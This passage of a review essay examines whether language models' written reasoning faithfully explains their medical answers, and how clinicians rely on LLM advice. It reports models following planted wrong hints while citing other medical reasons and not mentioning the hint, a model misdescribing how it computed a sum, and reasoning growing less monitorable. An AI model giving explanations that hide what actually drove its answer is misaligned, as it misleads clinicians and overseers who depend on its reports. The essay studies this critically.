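This is the share of the cited concepts whose removal changes the answer. In their worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further evaluation is most likely to find. GPT-4o-mini chose option A, low parathyroid hormone, because it suspected DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five concepts:

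| Concept removed | Answer | Counted as causal |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (the jaw and palate) | Unchanged | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5 = 0.60. But two of the removed items, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's own diagnosis and answer, not findings in the newborn. If only the three findings counted, the score would be 1/3, or about 0.33.

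Even the result for the heart defect is uncertain. In another experiment, the researchers reworded the same question three times without changing its clinical content, and GPT-4o-mini changed its answer once. Removing something irrelevant might therefore also have changed the answer.

Across all six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. When Bolla and colleagues repeated each question ten times, about 12% of the answers, averaged across the models, differed from the usual one. If the answers varied as much in the removal test, chance could account for roughly half of the changes. The researchers do not describe a correction for this.

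### When two findings are each enough

Random variation can make reasoning look more faithful than it is. Redundant evidence, like the lipase result and CT scan that both pointed to pancreatitis, has the opposite effect. Suppose an exam question describes a woman with joint pain, a butterfly-shaped rash across her cheeks and antibodies to double-stranded DNA. Imagine a model that answers "lupus" if it sees either the rash or the antibodies:

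| Rash | Antibodies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Lupus |
| Removed | Present | Lupus |
| Present | Removed | Lupus |
| Removed | Removed | Another disease |

The model uses both findings, but if its explanation cites only these two, its Causal Faithfulness Score is 0. A model that ignored both findings and always answered "lupus" would also score 0.

The score also counts a removal only if it changes the model's answer. If removing a finding lowered the model's probability for lupus from 95% to 60%, the finding mattered, but the answer would still be lupus, so the score would not count it.

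This makes it hard to accept the most striking result from Bolla and colleagues, that correct answers seemed less faithful (average score 0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398). They suggest that a model can reach a correct answer by a shortcut and then justify it with plausible clinical language. That may be true, but easy exam questions also tend to contain several clues that point to the same answer. A model that used all of them would get the question right and receive a low score.

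Wrong answers could score higher simply because the model was unsure. If two options are almost equally likely, nearly any change to the question could change the answer. The other results also fit this explanation, since scores were lower when a model answered more consistently and higher on harder questions. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, though there were only 23 hard questions.

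Removing several findings at once would help to distinguish these explanations. If the answer changes only after both the rash and the antibodies are removed, either finding was enough to support it. If the answer stays the same after everything the model's explanation cites is removed, the explanation has left out what the answer depended on. Five concepts can be removed in 31 possible combinations, which is manageable for a short exam question. Both research teams propose removing several items at once in future work.

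Removing a phrase can also mislead, because the question may no longer make sense or the mask may signal that something important is missing. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that masking has little effect of this kind, but they recommend comparing it with neutral replacement text.

Both studies changed the question and looked at the answer, but neither edited the model's own reasoning. Their results therefore show which findings the answer depended on, but not whether writing the steps affected the answer. A model that chose lupus as soon as it read about the rash would give the same results as one that reached lupus through the written steps.

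Jiang, Peng and colleagues came closer to testing the steps themselves by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and measuring the probability of each answer option. With no reasoning yet written, the model gave its answer a probability of 0.75 before distillation and 0.64 afterwards. The distilled model also settled on its answer slightly later, which is the opposite of what they would expect if it simply chose an answer and then wrote reasoning to fit. On average, though, the model seems to have settled by about the second step, in solutions that averaged seven steps or more, so much of the text may have come after the choice.

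### Planting a wrong hint

Adding a hint gives clearer evidence, because the researchers know exactly what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues took the same 100 questions and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases:

| Model | Chose the wrong hinted option | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
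|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The study used a simple text search to detect mentions of the hint, which could have missed subtle ones. The results are still strong evidence that the explanations were incomplete, because in most cases the model switched to an answer it had not given without the hint, and then usually offered medical reasons for it. Claude mentioned the hint more often but followed it at about the same rate, so the mentions did not make its answers safer, though they would have given a reader a reason to check them.

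A blunt statement of the correct answer is unusual in a clinical prompt, and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat it as an instruction. The researchers also gave the models another irrelevant cue, three worked examples in which the right answer was always B, but it had little influence on their choices.

*MedOmni-45°*, by Ji, Guo and colleagues, uses hints that are closer to what a clinical system might receive. Some cite a guideline in support of an option, some present the user's own opinion, and others refer to an answer the model supposedly gave earlier. The benchmark has 1,804 multiple-choice questions and seven types of hint. Each type has two variants that favour different options, so every question appears in 15 versions, including one without a hint.

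The benchmark combines accuracy without hints, resistance to hints and openness about them. The researchers plot safety against performance, with a 45-degree diagonal representing a good balance. None of the seven models they tested got past the diagonal. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, came closest at 43.81 degrees.

As printed, the faithfulness measure can give a lower score to a model that is harder to mislead. It is the share of all hinted questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer and also mentioned the hint, so a model that never followed a hint would score 0. Suppose one model follows 80 of 100 hints and mentions the hint in 40 of those cases, while another follows only 10 and mentions the hint in all 10. The first scores 0.40 and the second 0.10, although the second was misled less often and mentioned the hint every time it followed one.

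Dividing the number of admissions by the number of switches would give 50% and 100%, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of faithfulness. The second model would still get credit for resisting hints in the separate score.

In the heart attack example, the family doctor's letter works like a hint. If the model adopts the diagnosis suggested in the letter but cites only the troponin in its explanation, the hospital doctor may think she has two independent opinions when she has one.

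### Whether written reasoning counts as an explanation

Wei and colleagues described written reasoning as a window into a model's behaviour. The most direct reply is *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. Barez, Wu and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on the stated reasons, the explanation includes every important cause, and the reasoning is sound.

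The evidence comes mainly from studies outside medicine. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table of sums, but when asked about its method, it described carrying the one. In other cases, a model made a mistake in a written step and then used the correct value later without comment, so someone who followed the steps exactly would have reached a different answer.

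Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim relied on the assumption that the written reasoning showed how the model worked. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the count is approximate, but it suggests that this assumption is common in medicine.

There is also a reasonable case for the value of written reasoning. The steps are part of the model's input when it produces its answer, so they can affect that answer. An explanation can also be useful even if it leaves out a great deal, as a doctor's note does. Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation needn't describe every computation, and they cite a warning from Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. For example, a model might be influenced by a hint without mentioning it and still accurately describe the other reasons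 for its answer.

Much of the disagreement is about what the reader wants to use the text for. A doctor can check its claims against the record, and catching a false one is useful whether or not it led to the answer. She needs the text to be faithful when she wants to infer something it doesn't state, such as whether the advice would change if the troponin were normal, or whether the model relied on anything it didn't mention.

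Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use written reasoning to communicate and to monitor models, but separately testing any claim that it explains how a model reached its answer. Monitoring may be getting harder, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable.

### From exam questions to patient records

All of these removal and hint tests used exam-style questions, not patient records. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo reviewed ways to evaluate clinical reasoning and found only one clinical removal study, by Afolabi and colleagues. Their review was selective and did not include the study by Bolla and colleagues, so there may be others. They say no test exists for free-text reasoning over records that grow over time. Bao and colleagues removed results from real hospital records, but their agent made typed decisions and wrote no reasoning to compare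 them with.

Results from exam questions may not carry over to patient records, where removing a finding could have a smaller or larger effect. Clinicians copy notes forward, so a record might mention the same rash 12 times. A test that removed one mention would leave 11, and the model could seem not to use a finding that it relied on heavily. A real diagnosis may also depend on a single result in hundreds of pages, and removing that result could change the model's answer.

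The answers are also harder to compare. A multiple-choice exam answer is a letter, so a change is obvious. If a model replaces "probable pneumonia, consider heart failure" with "heart failure, possible pneumonia", researchers have to decide beforehand whether that counts as a different answer. They could ask clinicians whether the change would affect treatment.

Tests that use hints may be easier for hospitals to adapt. A hospital could insert a wrong working diagnosis into copies of old referral letters and run the system several times with and without it. It could then count how often the system adopted the wrong diagnosis and how often its explanation mentioned the letter. Afolabi and colleagues suggest similar tests with contradictory vital signs, inconsistent lab results and records that mix information from two patients. None of these tests requires access to the model's internal workings,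 so a hospital could run them on a commercial system before any clinician relied on its explanations.

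## A trial of diagnoses shown with and without reasoning

Written reasoning might help a doctor even if it isn't faithful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by showing some of 101 American radiologists the model's reasoning and others only its answer, then comparing their decisions. Those who saw written reasoning made the most correct diagnoses, but they were no better at resisting the model's mistakes than those who saw a short answer.

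### What the radiologists saw

Each radiologist worked online and diagnosed the same 20 patients, whose cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had one or two CT or MRI images and a description that averaged 55 words. The radiologists had to type a diagnosis, whereas the original challenge is multiple choice.

One group had no help. The other three saw advice from a February 2024 version of GPT-4, which had received the same text and images. Each group saw a different format:

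- **Bare diagnosis:** GPT-4's response to a plain request to diagnose the patient.
- **Differential:** a list of the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification.
- **Written reasoning:** one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

The bare diagnosis averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, so the trial in effect compares a short explanation with a long one. The written reasoning averaged 189 words and the differential 209. At 250 words a minute, the reasoning would take about 45 seconds to read and the bare diagnosis about 15.

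One of the patients was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans had found a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. Spitzer and colleagues reproduce all three outputs for her. The bare-diagnosis output had two sentences about the scans, followed by a diagnosis of metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma of the eye. The differential listed metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma.

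GPT-4 named metastatic ocular melanoma and then gave six reasons, the same order as in the answer-first prompt that Wei and colleagues tried. One reason had the heading "Pathological Confirmation", although the description contained no laboratory result, only the fact that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis. A radiologist could catch this overstatement in seconds because she had the whole description in front of her.

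### How much the reasoning helped

Spitzer and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of the 20 patients that each radiologist diagnosed correctly. The differences between groups are in percentage points:

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis over no help | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Differential over no help | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Written reasoning over no help | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
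| Written reasoning over bare diagnosis | 7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Written reasoning over differential | 9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |

Each patient counts for five points, so radiologists who saw written reasoning diagnosed about 2.4 more patients correctly than those with no help, and 1.4 more than those who saw only the diagnosis. The confidence interval for the second comparison runs from almost no benefit to nearly three patients.

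The advantage over the bare diagnosis has a P value of 0.040, just under the 0.05 threshold that Spitzer and colleagues used for every test. A simple correction for the three comparisons between formats would lower the threshold to about 0.017. The advantage over the differential (P = 0.004) would still be significant, but the advantage over the bare diagnosis would not.

The groups were also small, with 24 radiologists receiving no help, 24 the diagnosis alone, 30 the differential and 23 written reasoning. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish, 11 failed an attention check and two were duplicate entries. Random assignment balances skill on average, but groups this small can still differ by chance, and uneven dropout could widen the difference. The paper acknowledges that it can't fully rule out differences in skill.

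GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who had its help. A format could therefore have raised accuracy just by leading radiologists to follow the model more often, even if they couldn't tell good advice from bad.

### Right advice and wrong advice

Spitzer and colleagues measured adherence, the share of answers that matched the model's diagnosis. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, adherence was 30.4% with written reasoning, 30.6% with the diagnosis alone and 80.0% with the differential (counting only the first diagnosis on the list).

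The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether to follow the advice. LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release about the trial, goes further and warns that short answers can foster misplaced confidence. The adherence figures support this warning for the differential diagnosis, but not for a diagnosis given alone.

The published percentages and group sizes make it possible to work out how many answers matched the model's diagnosis in the other two groups:

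| | Bare diagnosis | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model diagnosed correctly | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Answers that matched a correct diagnosis | 320 of 360 (88.9%) | 340 of 368 (92.4%) |
| Answers that matched a wrong diagnosis | 34 of 120 (28.3%) | 28 of 92 (30.4%) |

These counts are a reconstruction, but no others fit the percentages. (The differential's published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of answers, so the method doesn't work there.)

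Radiologists gave correct answers that matched the model's in 66.7% of all answers with the bare diagnosis and 73.9% with written reasoning. This 7.2-point gap is the entire advantage that the trial measured. About 4.5 points came from the model being right about one more patient, and the other 2.7 from radiologists agreeing with correct advice slightly more often.

The extra patient may have been due to chance, since Spitzer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in GPT-4's own accuracy between the two prompts and used a setting that makes its output vary from run to run. If the reasoning prompt did improve the model's diagnoses, a hospital could get that part of the benefit without showing clinicians the reasoning.

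Adherence also has limits as a measure. The radiologists did not record a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so someone who would have made the same mistake alone counts as having followed the model. Adherence also doesn't measure whether radiologists who overrode wrong advice found the right diagnosis. In the written-reasoning group, most of the 64 answers that overrode wrong advice were also wrong. Fewer than 28 can have been correct, because the group's overall accuracy was below the model's 80%.

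### Why the differential did badly

Doctors routinely list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, so it is surprising that the list format helped least. The lists' length can't easily explain this, because the written reasoning was nearly as long.

GPT-4 ranked a wrong diagnosis first for seven patients. For three of them, it listed the right diagnosis second, so the radiologist could have picked it from the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may look complete, which discourages doctors from considering others. They cite older research in which people overlooked missing branches in diagrams of possible faults. This effect could explain why radiologists missed a disease that wasn't on the list, but not why they would pass over a correct diagnosis listed second.

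Some of the difference may come from which mistakes the model made in each format. The model was wrong about seven patients in this format and four with written reasoning, and the extra errors may have been ones radiologists often make on their own. In the eye case, for example, a radiologist with no help might also have written "metastatic carcinoma". A fairer test would show the same wrong diagnoses in every format.

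### Whether the radiologists used the steps

Errors in the model's written reasoning did not make radiologists less willing to accept a correct diagnosis. Adherence was 90.8% when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it was wrong, which suggests that radiologists were not checking the steps. The same reconstruction implies that half of the 16 correct diagnoses came with a wrong explanation.

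This didn't affect the diagnosis, because these radiologists were right to accept it. But it suggests that they mostly judged whether the diagnosis fitted the patient and paid less attention to whether each step was true. The trial couldn't test the opposite combination, a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, because GPT-4 never produced that combination when it wrote out its reasoning.

Radiologists also rated the three formats as similarly helpful. A hospital that chose a format based on its doctors' ratings might therefore have seen no reason to avoid the differential.

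### Checks on the result

Spitzer and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran many further analyses. Two of these address the problem that the model was more accurate in some formats than in others.

The first analysis used all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists still had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly with written reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. For example, a radiologist who would be right 70% of the time with the diagnosis alone would be right about 79% of the time with the reasoning.

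The second analysis kept only the patients for whom all three formats had a correct diagnosis and explanation, or all three had a wrong one. In this subset, written reasoning had no significant effect. The paper notes that this excludes the cases where the model's help made the most difference. Having fewer cases also makes a real effect harder to detect. Still, this is the most direct comparison of the formats with equally good advice, and it doesn't confirm the benefit. The accuracy figures for this analysis contradict one another, so the size of any remaining difference is unclear.

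Another analysis adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar traits. According to the text, the advantage of written reasoning over the bare diagnosis was then 7.0 points (interval −0.9 to 14.9) and no longer significant. But the paper gives the same figures for a comparison with the group that had no help. The 7.0 points are probably the benefit of the bare diagnosis over no help, though the published text doesn't settle this. If they are, the adjusted advantage of written reasoning over the bare diagnosis would be about 8 points, since written reasoning's benefit over no help was 15.1 points.

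Adjusting for decision time and for the length of the advice and answers reduced the advantage over the bare diagnosis to 2.5 points. The adjusted figure is hard to interpret because much of the difference between the two formats is length.

The trial therefore gives fairly strong evidence that written reasoning is better than a five-item differential for these cases, but only weak evidence that it is better than a short answer. That weaker evidence depends partly on the model having been right about one more patient.

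### How far the result applies to patient records

The trial tested one specialty and an old model. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on these cases, but the remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. The cases were public, so GPT-4 could have been trained on them. When Spitzer and colleagues gave it the beginnings of the case descriptions, it did not reproduce the rest. It therefore probably had not memorised the text, but it could still have been trained on the answers. That would affect the comparisons with unaided radiologists more than the comparisons between formats.

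The paper gives the dates of the experiment as November and December 2025, but the year is probably a mistake for 2024. *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from March 2025, already reported the same number of radiologists and the same main results. The ethics approval number also contains the year 2024.

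A more serious limit for clinical software is that the radiologists had no patient records. They could check every step against a few lines of text and an image on the same screen. In the potassium case, the doctor has to leave the explanation to look up the latest blood test, and a longer explanation may contain a dozen facts to look up. Checking would take longer, so she might check less. But a record also gives her more opportunities to find a false premise, and reasoning that states the premise could be more useful than it was in this trial.

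The radiologists also had no time limit, and no patient was at risk. The trial did not measure treatment, how dangerous the wrong diagnoses were, or what happened to patients.

### A similar trial with a different result

A search found no trial that repeats this comparison with patient records, although one may exist. The closest study is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint about 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published a later version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

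Each physician saw 12 images with one of four types of help:

- a predicted diagnosis with the program's confidence in it
- the prediction and a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced it
- the prediction and similar images with the same diagnosis
- the prediction and a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images

A separate image-recognition program made all the predictions, so GPT-4V was explaining another program's answers. This setup is less like a language model that reasons stepwise to its own answer. But the trial has an advantage over the radiology trial because the advice was designed to be right about 79% of the time in every group, so no format could do better just because its advice was more accurate.

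Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with no explanation. That is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better.

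Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any group, so Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians were resilient to it. But physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the program's wrong diagnosis would get the same score. The written explanations did benefit physicians in one way, by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy than it was without any help.

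The two trials had opposite results on whether an explanation improves on a short answer, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because a benefit of one to four points would fit both confidence intervals. The tasks were also very different. Radiologists read scans in their own specialty, while primary care physicians attempted difficult skin diagnoses without the patient's age or history.

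Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that physicians resisted wrong answers much less often when they thought a citation supported the answer. But every physician saw citations, so the study can't show whether they did better or worse than they would have with the answer alone.

Some developers have chosen not to show the reasoning. In the primary care study *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the researchers withheld it from doctors, largely because it was too long to review before seeing each patient. They also argue that showing it would probably not improve diagnosis, but they did not test this.

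Researchers could settle the question for record-based software with a trial that shows the same diagnoses, some right and some wrong, to some doctors with reasoning and to others without. Each doctor would get the full record and give her own diagnosis before seeing the advice, and the researchers would log which entries she opened to check it. Some of the wrong advice should be based on an outdated result, since written reasoning ought to help doctors find that mistake.

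## Over-reliance on wrong advice and what reduces it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The doctor in the potassium case would show automation bias if she avoided the antibiotic on the system's advice without opening the latest blood test.

Written reasoning could make a clinician less likely to follow wrong advice by prompting her to check it, or more likely by reassuring her. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, point out that unsure people tend to hesitate or hedge, which warns the listener. A language model explains wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so its fluency doesn't warn the clinician in this way.

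Vague explanations may be the worst kind, because they can persuade people while giving them little to check. In the skin-condition study by Xu and colleagues, people without medical training found vague or generic explanations more convincing, Zewe reports. Written explanations raised these people's accuracy by about 13% when the program was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI.

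### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is what clinicians say about a system, such as how accurate they think it is, while reliance is what they do with its advice. A doctor can say she distrusts a system and still regularly follow its advice. Her reliance is appropriate if she follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice.

Chanda and colleagues measured appropriate reliance with two rates, using only the cases where either the physician or the system was right at first, but not both:

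AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the system's right answer / cases where the physician was wrong and the system right

self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the physician was right and the system wrong

A physician who always followed the system would have an AI reliance of 100% and a self-reliance of 0%.

In a study of CORA, a system built on Llama-4 Scout, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and citations and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They accepted 64.3% of the advice that would have corrected them (AI reliance) and kept 64.6% of the right answers that CORA contradicted (self-reliance).

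Both rates varied greatly with whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | Saw a supporting citation | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliance | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Self-reliance | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it. But the self-reliance figures come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. Physicians may already have been unsure about the questions that came with misleading sources, and unsure physicians defer to advice more easily.

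### Right advice that physicians did not use

An early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), suggested that physicians relied on language models too little. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six vignettes. Half could use only conventional resources, such as web searches and reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. The vignettes came from real patients and had never been public. For each one, the physicians had to list three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the whole answer.

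Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points was not significant (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The physicians with access seem to have left a lot of good advice unused, although some may never have received it. They wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt used to test GPT-4 on its own. Of the 25 physicians with access, 16 had previously used such models less than once a month or not at all.

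GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials have found larger benefits. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 92 physicians made management decisions. Those with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but did about as well as GPT-4 alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model's help were more accurate than both unaided students and the model alone, which is unusual.

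Other researchers have changed how the physician and the model work together, instead of just giving the physician a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested collaborative workflows for diagnosis with 70 clinicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports on a system that made suggestions while physicians questioned a simulated patient. The paper's review of earlier trials suggests that language models may help more when combined with collaborative workflows or training, but its own results included a sign of over-reliance.

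Higher average accuracy does not show that physicians can reject wrong advice. If a model is right 90% of the time, a physician who copies every answer will also be right 90% of the time.

### Flawed advice for trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues inserted errors into language model advice to test whether physicians would reject it. The study ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

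The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, using a rubric much like the one in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

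| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three vignettes for which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the other three. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

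Some of this loss may not have been automation bias, because the trial had no group without AI. The model's errors may have misled some physicians who would have made the right diagnosis alone. Others may have missed the diagnosis anyway, and scored lower than the control group only because they didn't have the help of good advice. The researchers could have separated the two by recording each physician's own diagnosis before showing the AI's advice, as Chanda and colleagues did.

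The trial was also small, and its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 people as enrolled, six more than the results include.

### What the explanation adds to a wrong answer

Khanna and colleagues compared flawed advice with and without an explanation, which Qazi and colleagues did not. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 prescribing questions each. For every question, students divided 100 points among five medicines according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and divided the points again. Some students saw only the recommendation, and others also saw an explanation.

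The explanation raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The average effect was therefore positive:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

At these rates, explanations would help on average with any model that was right more than about 44% of the time. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and some prescribing mistakes are more serious than others.

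The effect of explanations also varied widely between students. Those who knew more and had appropriate doubts, the students who most resemble a careful doctor, gained only 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice, for a net loss of about 0.7 points. Overconfident students with less knowledge benefited most.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found an even greater imbalance between harm and benefit. They randomly assigned 111 medical students, none of whom had begun their main clinical rotations, to three groups. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam with no explanation, a correct explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations often drew a false conclusion from true premises. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports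 these results:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Mean confidence (3-point scale) | Wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Misleading explanations clearly did harm, but it is strange that correct ones helped so little. Students without explanations did about as well as they would have by guessing among four or five options, so they had plenty of room to improve. Students given misleading explanations chose the option those explanations promoted in about 64% of their answers, compared with about 20% for students without explanations. Correct explanations raised the share of right answers by only two percentage points. It is hard to see why students would follow wrong explanations so readily and ignore right ones, unless the right ones pointed less clearly to an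 option. The journal first released the paper unedited, and the size of this imbalance needs confirming.

The effect on confidence is easier to believe. Students' confidence rose by about the same amount with either kind of explanation, and those given misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Khanna and colleagues also found that explanations made students more certain when the advice was wrong. A student who feels sure has less reason to look something up or ask a colleague.

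### What clinicians say and what they do

Clinicians often say that they check a model's advice. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in Germany between March and June 2026 for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Eight used AI daily, and the most common use was getting ideas for possible diagnoses in unclear cases. Nine said they used it to check a view they had already formed. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

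They most often checked answers against guidelines and established references. Some also opened the model's sources or questioned it again. But one trainee pointed out that a doctor needs some knowledge to notice a mistake, which is a problem if she asked the model because she lacked that knowledge. Many general practitioners also work without a senior colleague nearby, and some trainees used AI for the reassurance a senior colleague would have given them in a hospital.

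Fourteen of the 17 said the decision stays with the physician. Three admitted that a model's answer had strongly influenced them or nearly had, and others may have been influenced without noticing.

Rahdari and colleagues observed 12 clinicians thinking aloud as they worked through complex vignettes with a chatbot. The clinicians readily gave the chatbot detailed patient information but then tended to scan its reply for one cue that confirmed their view and move on. This is a poor way to use written reasoning, because a false premise may be in a line they skip.

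Clinicians who had to write a note to a specialist and use it as their prompt engaged more deeply with the reply. Clinicians also criticized the reasoning more when it was laid out visually than when it was written in paragraphs, because they could quickly compare its parts. They disliked probabilities and information in nested menus. The study examined how clinicians used and perceived these tools, so it can't show whether closer engagement led to better decisions.

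None of these studies tested whether clinicians who wanted more transparency were better at rejecting wrong advice. The indirect evidence is discouraging. The radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues rated three formats as similarly helpful even though accuracy differed between them. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians in the trust-calibration group still overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30% and diagnosed no better than the others.

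Clinicians' preferences are still useful to designers, because doctors won't read something they find irritating. But to find out whether a feature prevents errors, designers have to test it with wrong advice.

### Confidence signals

The most direct test of a remedy is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), from the same research team as the trial in Pakistan. In this study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and this time both study groups received them.

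One group also got a two-part nudge, a cue that steers attention without restricting choices. The first part was a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, meant to keep physicians from expecting it to be always right. The second part was a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, based on an average across three language models from different families.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives only this average for all six vignettes, not separate effects for flawed and correct advice. A similar average could result from a 15-point gain on flawed advice with no change on correct advice, or from a 20-point gain on flawed advice and a 5-point loss on correct advice if the nudge made physicians suspicious of all advice.

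Both would look the same in a trial where half of the advice is wrong. In a clinic where the model is wrong in one case out of ten, the first would raise the average score by 1.5 points and the second would lower it by 2.5:

0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.5

0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5

The planted errors may also have been easier to flag than real ones. The researchers wrote them into advice from a capable model, so other capable models had a good chance of spotting them. Other models are more likely to share the mistakes a model makes itself. If the record search in the potassium case returned only the August result, all three rating models would be given the 5.9 reading and could give the bad advice a green light.

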